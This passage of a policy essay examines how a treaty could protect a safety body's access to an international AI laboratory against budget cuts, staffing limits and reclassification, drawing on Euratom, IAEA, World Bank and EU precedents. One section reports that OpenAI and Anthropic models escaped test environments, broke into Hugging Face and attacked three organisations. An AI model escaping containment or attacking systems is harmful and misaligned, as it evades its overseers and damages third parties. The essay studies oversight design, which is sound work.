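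Drafters can strengthen the duty by delaying changes. For instance, a regulation could provide that any cut in access takes effect after 90 days and does not apply to inspections already under way. The delay would also have to apply to its own repeal, or the council could repeal it and cut access on the same day. The council could still close off future models, but not a model that inspectors had just started to worry about.

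### Money, staff and chips

A council can narrow access through the budget without imposing any new condition. Suppose the treaty covers every model, and a team of inspectors needs 20 working days to examine one model's internals thoroughly. One team can then examine about 12 models a year, so the safety body needs two teams if the laboratory trains 24. If the council pays for only one, half the models get no thorough examination, even though the safety body has a right to see them all.

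A safety body's share of the laboratory's spending can shrink even if its budget rises every year and nobody votes for a cut. If the body starts with 5 per cent of the laboratory's spending and its budget grows by 5 per cent a year, while the laboratory's total grows by 30 per cent a year, then after five years it has about 28 per cent more money than at the start, but only 1.7 per cent of the total.

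A director can also limit the access of a well-funded safety body. One who controls hiring can leave inspectors' posts empty, and one who controls the computing cluster can put their tests at the back of the queue. Without computing time, the body could only read documents. Its budget should therefore include chip-hours that it can spend without management's approval.

### The *Effect of Awards* opinion

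Even a hostile council cannot refuse to pay compensation awarded by the organization's administrative tribunal. In 1953 the UN Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for money to compensate eleven former officials who had been dismissed and had won their cases in the UN Administrative Tribunal. The United States and some other governments did not want to pay, so the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse.

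In its 1954 opinion, *Effect of Awards*, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the UN General Assembly could not refuse to pay compensation awarded by the UN Administrative Tribunal. Opponents of payment relied on the Assembly's power over the budget, which the UN Charter grants in broad terms. The court replied that this power is not absolute, because some spending meets obligations the organisation has already incurred. The tribunal's final judgments created such obligations, so the Assembly had to pay.

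However, the court accepted that the Assembly could amend the tribunal's statute for the future. The Assembly did so in 1955, when it added a procedure for reviewing judgments.

The opinion would give a safety body only limited help, because it protects existing debts but not next year's budget. If the body has signed five-year contracts with its inspectors and a three-year lease on computing time, the council must honour them. The opinion would not oblige the council to pay for more inspectors or to replace those who leave.

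Drafters can use the distinction by letting the safety body sign long contracts in its own name. This would turn part of its future budget into obligations, so a council that wanted to defund the body would have to wait for the contracts to expire. But the laboratory would also find it hard to remove inspectors who proved incompetent. A treaty that fixed a minimum budget would protect the body more, since the minimum would itself be an obligation that an ordinary budget vote could not cancel.

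### Who writes the safety body's budget request

Since 1993, the Bank has had to give the Inspection Panel "such budgetary resources as shall be sufficient to carry out its activities". The phrase sets no amount and does not specify who judges what is sufficient, though the Board can interpret the resolution that contains it. The Board also decides what the Panel's full-time members earn, but it starts from a figure recommended by the Bank's President, who heads the management they inspect.

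The EU Court of Auditors has a better arrangement. The treaties make it an EU institution with its own section in the EU budget. Under Article 314 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it estimates its own spending needs. The European Commission, which spends most of the money that the auditors check, combines the institutions' estimates into a draft budget. The Commission may put in different figures, but the European Parliament and the Council of member governments decide the final budget. The auditors also examine the Parliament and the Council, so they still depend on bodies they inspect, but no single one of those bodies controls the result.

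The UN's Joint Inspection Unit is more exposed to pressure through its budget. According to its *Standards and guidelines*, it is the only body that may inspect, evaluate and investigate throughout the UN system. The organisations it inspects share its costs. The UN Secretary-General, who heads one of them, prepares the budget estimate from the unit's proposals after consulting the heads of the others. The General Assembly then decides the budget, and the unit can send a representative to the discussion.

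An organisation that pays part of its inspector's costs has a reason to want a cheaper inspector, even if it has nothing to hide. According to its guidelines, the unit in practice conducts relatively few investigations and concentrates on evaluations and inspections. Lack of money may not be the reason, but an overseer that has to choose among its tasks can easily postpone the ones that annoy its funders.

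A laboratory could accidentally recreate this problem by charging each inspection to the team being inspected, as some companies do with internal services. Team leaders would then see how much the safety body cost them. Paying for inspections from a separate line in the council's budget avoids this.

Outside funders can also help inspectors. In 1993 a subcommittee of the US Congress chaired by Barney Frank threatened to withhold US money from the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries unless the Bank made reforms, including an accountability mechanism. The Inspection Panel's history treats this pressure as the start of the final stage in the Panel's creation. A parliament that pays for an AI laboratory could likewise make its contribution conditional on inspectors' access. It could also threaten to withhold the money because inspectors were slowing down a project it favoured.

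### Clauses that protect the right, and their costs

A non-impairment clause is the broadest protection. It might provide that no regulation, directive or budget decision may impair the safety body's access. This covers obstructions the drafters did not foresee, such as moving the inspectors' terminals to an unsuitable building. But nearly every rule impairs access a little, even a requirement to sign in at the door, so the clause will cause disputes that someone impartial must settle.

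A rule against regression also needs a baseline, as the planned merger of two World Bank Group accountability bodies shows. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) sets out terms of reference that include "no regression of policies and mandates", but the two bodies have different policies. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) can start an investigation itself, and the Inspection Panel cannot. If the new mechanism follows the Panel's rule, inspection of private lending will become weaker, while inspection of the lending the Panel covers will stay the same. Bank Information Center wants the CAO's rule as the minimum for both.

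A laboratory could use the access that inspectors have on its opening day as the baseline. It could also raise that baseline with each improvement the council adds later, so that access never shrinks. But a council that can't reverse an experiment will be reluctant to try one, so temporary additions should probably be exempt if the council labels them as temporary from the start.

A closed list of permitted conditions is more precise. The treaty might let the laboratory require identity checks, secure rooms and a short wait in an emergency, and forbid every other condition. The six criteria that limit the Inspection Panel's Board work like this. The list stops management from adding conditions, and an inspector can check it quickly. However, it would also block some sensible new conditions. If the laboratory later builds a wet lab where its AI designs proteins, inspectors should wear protective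 clothing, and requiring this should not take a treaty amendment. A general entry for physical safety, limited to how inspectors enter and not whether they may, would cover this case.

Under deemed approval, a request succeeds if the director does not answer it within 24 hours, so the director cannot block access by delaying. The World Bank uses a version of this for the Panel's proposals to check an action plan, which pass unless a Board member objects. In a laboratory, the computing cluster could open the inspector's account automatically at the deadline, so that management would have to act to keep her out.

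Deemed approval can let through a request that should have been refused, simply because nobody objected in time. A security officer on holiday might, for example, miss a request from an inspector whose account a spy has taken over. Deemed approval therefore suits requests for particular models or logs better than security clearances for people. Even for requests, it helps little if the director can object without giving a reason, so an objection should have to cite a condition on the closed list.

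The budgetary equivalent of a closed list is a funding floor or formula. Unlike the World Bank's "sufficient" resources, a figure such as 4 per cent of the laboratory's chip-hours leaves little room for dispute. The allocation also grows with the laboratory, which would have prevented the fall from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent in the earlier example. But management can reduce the allocation by shrinking the total from which it is calculated. If half of the training moves to a contractor's data centre, the safety body loses half of its computing time but has just as many models to examine. The formula should therefore count all computing done for the laboratory, wherever it takes place.

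A fixed percentage also provides less money in a bad year, when a laboratory under pressure may be cutting corners. Drafters could guarantee the percentage or last year's amount, whichever is higher. But that would force the council to cut research more deeply in a crisis, and some members will reasonably resent paying for inspectors who have fewer models to inspect. A low guaranteed minimum, with anything above it set through the ordinary budget, may be easier to agree on than a generous formula, though it leaves the additional funding open to cuts.

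The safety body's budget request should reach the council unaltered. The director may attach comments or suggest another figure alongside it, much as the Commission can with the EU auditors' estimate. Council members then know how much the inspectors think they need. The drawback is that the safety body has little reason to keep its request low. Most departments ask for more than they expect to get, and a council with no independent view of inspection costs will have trouble telling whether a request is inflated.

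The least burdensome of these protections is to require a council to publish its reasons for cutting the safety body's budget or suspending its work, along with the number of inspections it expects to lose. Some explanations would reveal secrets, so the treaty could allow a confidential annex that every member government receives. More than 60 nonprofits and development finance experts criticised the Board's decision on the CAO's microfinance cases, but they did so after the Board had acted, and they did not save the cases. If a council has to publish its reasons 30 days before the vote, the safety body can respond while members are still deciding.

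## How can access be narrowed by reclassifying what is inspected?

Reclassification narrows an access right by moving something into a category that the right does not cover. Whoever controls the categories therefore controls much of the right. Reclassifying something may take only a new entry on a form, whereas cutting the safety body's budget requires a council vote, which members will notice. Governments have used a military category to withhold even information about waste from a training reactor, and EU regulators are now finding out whether a research category denies them access to AI models that broke into other organisations' systems. The best protection is an access right that covers everything the laboratory does unless the treaty names an exemption, although the founders would still have to bargain over military secrets.

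### Four labels in one project

Suppose the founding treaty grants access to the laboratory's models, training runs, records and staff, but exempts records that a member government classifies for national security. A council regulation defines a training run as any run that uses at least 10^24 operations, so that inspectors need not deal with every small test. The laboratory plans to use 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model that finds security flaws in software. One member wants the model for its military cyber command, and the director would rather keep inspectors away.

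The director splits the training into four stages of 7.5 × 10^23 operations, each starting from the last checkpoint of the one before. A management directive requires team leaders to register anything below the council's threshold as an "experiment", so no stage counts as a training run. The council then adopts a regulation that defines a model built into a partner's product as a "component" of that product. When the engineers' contracts come up for renewal, the director rehires them through an outside firm, so they are no longer "staff". Finally, the member government labels the test results as national security records.

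| Open to inspectors before | New label | Who applies it | Legal level of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Small experiment | The director | Management directive |
| Model | Component of a partner's product | The council | Council regulation |
| Engineer | Contractor | The director | Individual contracts, under the council's staff regulation |
| Test results | National security record | A member government | None, because the treaty already allows it |

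The access article still reads exactly as it did on the first day, but inspectors can see almost nothing of the project.

A tribunal would probably reject the split run as an obvious evasion. It might also annul the component regulation, since a lower rule cannot exempt a model from a treaty right. The contractors are a harder case, because laboratories also hire outside firms for legitimate reasons. The national security stamp is the safest of the four for those who use it, because it rests on the treaty. If all twelve members must ratify an amendment, the government that holds the stamp can block its removal.

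### The reactor at Greenwich

Euratom's founding treaty has a fairly careful defence exemption. Article 84 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* first forbids inspectors to treat nuclear material differently according to its intended use, so an operator cannot avoid inspection by calling uranium "research material". It then exempts material intended for defence, but only if the material is being specially processed for that purpose or, after processing, is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Uranium that a government has merely earmarked for its navy stays open to inspection.

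A laboratory could copy this test. A model that a member wanted for its navy would remain open to inspection until engineers began training it on classified data. By then, inspectors would have seen the general-purpose model it was built on, which provides most of its abilities.

Article 84 limits only the treaty's chapter on safeguards. In Case C-61/03, the EU's Court of Justice found a much wider military exclusion that no article states. The case concerned Jason, a reactor that Britain's Ministry of Defence ran at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996. Article 37 requires governments to send the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Commission sued because Britain had not provided this data for Jason's dismantling. The British government had already told parliament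 that the treaty did not apply to military activities (Hansard, 2001).

Leendert Geelhoed, the Advocate General in the case, proposed a narrower exemption. He advised that governments should hand over data on military reactors unless this would compromise essential national security interests, according to NEI Magazine, which covers the nuclear industry. In 2005 the judges went further in Britain's favour, holding that the treaty "is not applicable to uses of nuclear energy for military purposes" and ordering the Commission to pay Britain's costs. NEI Magazine added that the Commission could possibly ask again under another treaty power, but would need support from the Council of member governments.

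According to a second InforMEA summary, the ruling opened a gap in EU oversight of how governments manage radioactive waste. Whether waste falls into the gap depends on who owns the reactor, not on how dangerous the waste is, since waste from a navy's reactor is no safer than the same waste from a university's.

Article 37 applies to "any plan", but the Commission could not apply it to military plans. A treaty that grants a safety body access to "every model" in an AI laboratory might likewise cover only civilian models. If the founders want the body to see military work, the treaty should mention it explicitly.

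### Australia's submarines

Paragraph 14 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets out a formal procedure for taking nuclear material out of inspection. The procedure exists because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its parties to build nuclear weapons but lets them power submarines with nuclear reactors, and navies do not want inspectors measuring the fuel inside their submarines.

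A state that wants to use inspected material for a permitted military purpose must tell the agency and promise not to make weapons with it. The two then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when inspection stops. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and inspection resumes as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency consents only to matters such as timing and reporting, and it does not approve the military activity or learn classified details about it.

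Australia intends to use this procedure for the nuclear-powered submarines it is acquiring through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. Five years after the partners announced the plan, Australia and the agency's secretariat are still negotiating the arrangement. Speaking for the partners on 10 September, the UK promised the agency's Board that the arrangement would come to it "for appropriate action" once the two sides had agreed on it (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). China regularly puts the subject on the Board's agenda. The three partners call this political interference in talks that the agency's Statute lets a member conduct directly and in confidence.

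They have a point, because Australia can hardly discuss a submarine's fuel in front of 35 governments. But "appropriate action" leaves open whether the Board could refuse the arrangement or only take note of it. A laboratory's treaty should settle in advance who can reject an exemption, because members will find this much harder to agree on once a particular government is asking for one.

Paragraph 14 still gives inspectors more information than a plain military exclusion would, because they know that the exempt material exists, how much there is and roughly when they will see it again. After the Jason ruling, the Commission had no comparable right under Article 37 to be told about military waste.

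### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Two incidents last summer started a dispute over the AI Act's exemption for models still in research or development, and what it lets regulators investigate. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

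Some lawyers think the Commission has no power to go further. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thinks it is a stretch to treat a model's escape as putting it into service. The Act's explanatory preamble gives this view good support. Recital 25, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves product-oriented testing outside the Act until the company puts the product into service or on the market. In its own guidance, the Commission also tells companies that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act.

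A Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Commission took a broader line in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), saying that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run.

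The official's version would be of little use to inspectors, because they could examine a model after it had broken into servers but not beforehand, when they might have prevented the break-in. The lifecycle version would let them examine the model earlier, but it is hard to apply to a model that the company never intends to release.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes a more careful argument that the Act could cover unreleased models. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the company's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a company's model counts as on the market once the company builds it into a system that it puts into service. A model that employees already use at work could therefore fall under the Act even if no customer has used it. The exemption for scientific research would not help the company much, because it applies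 only to models developed and used for that "sole purpose". However, Pistillo accepts that testing before any internal use is arguably outside the Act.

On this argument, the Hugging Face case depends on what else OpenAI was doing with its models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, according to which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. If the company had only tested that model, Scannell's reading fits the text better. If employees also relied on it for ordinary work, Pistillo's argument has some force, though OpenAI could reply that the work took place in California, not the EU.

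The dispute remains open, and officially the Commission has only asked for information and is still assessing the replies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even a successful investigation might not settle much for later incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that companies may not have to report future escapes, although OpenAI did have to report this one.

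The Act reasonably protects research, since a university should not need a compliance department to train a small model. Its rules begin at release because it regulates products. A laboratory that may never sell anything needs a different threshold, such as one based on the model's abilities or the computing power used to train it.

### Clauses that make relabelling harder

The treaty could grant access to all work that the organisation does, pays for or controls, and to everyone who takes part in it. Management would then have to find an exemption to withhold access, instead of the safety body having to find a definition that grants it. The labels "experiment", "component" and "contractor" would make no difference. Only the national security stamp could still limit access, because it is an exemption.

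A director could still narrow access by arguing that a subsidiary or a partner company is not part of "the organisation". Extending access to any model derived from the laboratory's weights would close most of that gap. The drafters would also need to exempt material that inspectors should not read, such as employees' medical files.

Some definitions will remain, and they need the same protection as the right itself. In the draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a council majority can change them, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the definitions used only for challenge inspections from its quick amendment procedure. But a threshold of 10^24 operations will soon be out of date if all twelve members must ratify any change. The founding treaty could therefore let seven of the twelve widen a definition but require all twelve to narrow one.

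It will not always be obvious whether a change narrows access. Suppose the council proposes to count all the training a set of weights has ever received, instead of counting each run separately. That would catch the split run at its second stage, when the total reaches 1.5 × 10^24. But if the same regulation raised the threshold to 10^25, the whole project would again fall below it. The safety body could be responsible for certifying that a change does not narrow access, and the council could appeal to the tribunal if it disagreed.

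Inspectors can contest an exemption only if they know about it. The treaty could make an exemption invalid until the safety body receives a notice stating who granted it, on what ground, for how long and how much computing the work will use. The body could then check the notices against the computing cluster's own meter. If the cluster delivered 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, open projects used 80 million and declared exemptions used 12 million, someone would have to account for the other 8 million. Euratom requires operators to keep records of their nuclear material for a similar purpose. This check can detect undeclared work but cannot identify it, and it fails if the training happens on computers that the safety body cannot meter.

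Disputes about labels take time, so it matters whether inspectors must wait for access until they are settled. For the three labels that the laboratory applies itself, inspectors should be able to see the material before the dispute is settled. Inspectors who are already cleared to see the laboratory's models learn no new kind of secret by opening an "experiment", and they can delete their notes if the tribunal later upholds the label. Wrongly opening a military file is more serious, because nobody can make an inspector forget it. For those records, inspectors could order only preservation, as in an emergency, until a judge with the right clearance has decided whether the stamp is genuine.

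Exemptions should also expire automatically. An exemption might end after twelve months or when the model returns to ordinary use, whichever comes first, much as inspection resumes under paragraph 14. Inspectors should then receive the logs from the exempt period. Otherwise a team could finish its most sensitive work in eleven months and let the exemption lapse, leaving inspectors no record of it. Time spent under an earlier label should count towards the limit, so that a team can't restart the twelve months by renaming an "experiment" a "pilot". A government whose secret stays sensitive for more than a year would have to apply again and explain why.

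### Would states let an international body judge their military secrets?

States would probably not let a global laboratory inspect systems they classify as military. Britain fought the Commission in court over general data on a reactor it had already shut down. The AUKUS partners object even to a regular debate about Australia's arrangement. EU governments excluded military systems from the AI Act, and they are much closer allies than the laboratory's members would be.

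Under most of these clauses, however, the safety body would judge whether a government had met the conditions for using the label, and would not need to judge a secret. Paragraph 14 likewise gives the agency a say over timing and reporting but not over the military activity. A safety body could know that a member had taken a model for military use on 3 March, and how much further training the model had received, without knowing the targets.

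An AI laboratory can give a navy a copy of a model and keep the original, whereas uranium put into a submarine leaves the civilian store. Inspectors could continue to study the original while the navy trained its copy on classified data in its own building, but they would miss whatever the extra training added. The navy's engineers could run tests supplied by the safety body and report only whether the model had passed. The engineers could cheat, though a result very different from the original's would raise questions.

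This works only if classified data stays out of the original model. If a government contributes such data to the training of a shared model, anyone who can examine the weights may be able to recover some of it, so that government will have a serious reason to keep inspectors out of the laboratory's main project. The treaty could forbid classified data in shared models, but some members would then contribute less, and the models might be worse at tasks those members care about.

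Governments will also disagree about how far "military" extends. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" is worth copying because it would keep a model used by both a navy and a civilian agency open to inspection. Some cases would still be unclear, such as a model that guards a power grid against hackers, which could belong to national security or ordinary public security. An analysis of the exclusion on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, stresses how hard the two are to separate in practice.

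If a large member refuses to join without a military exemption, the founders may have to grant one. A narrow exemption, with conditions like those in Article 84 and notices like those under paragraph 14, would be better than omitting the subject and hoping that general wording covers it. The Commission relied on general wording in the Jason case and lost access to the whole military field.
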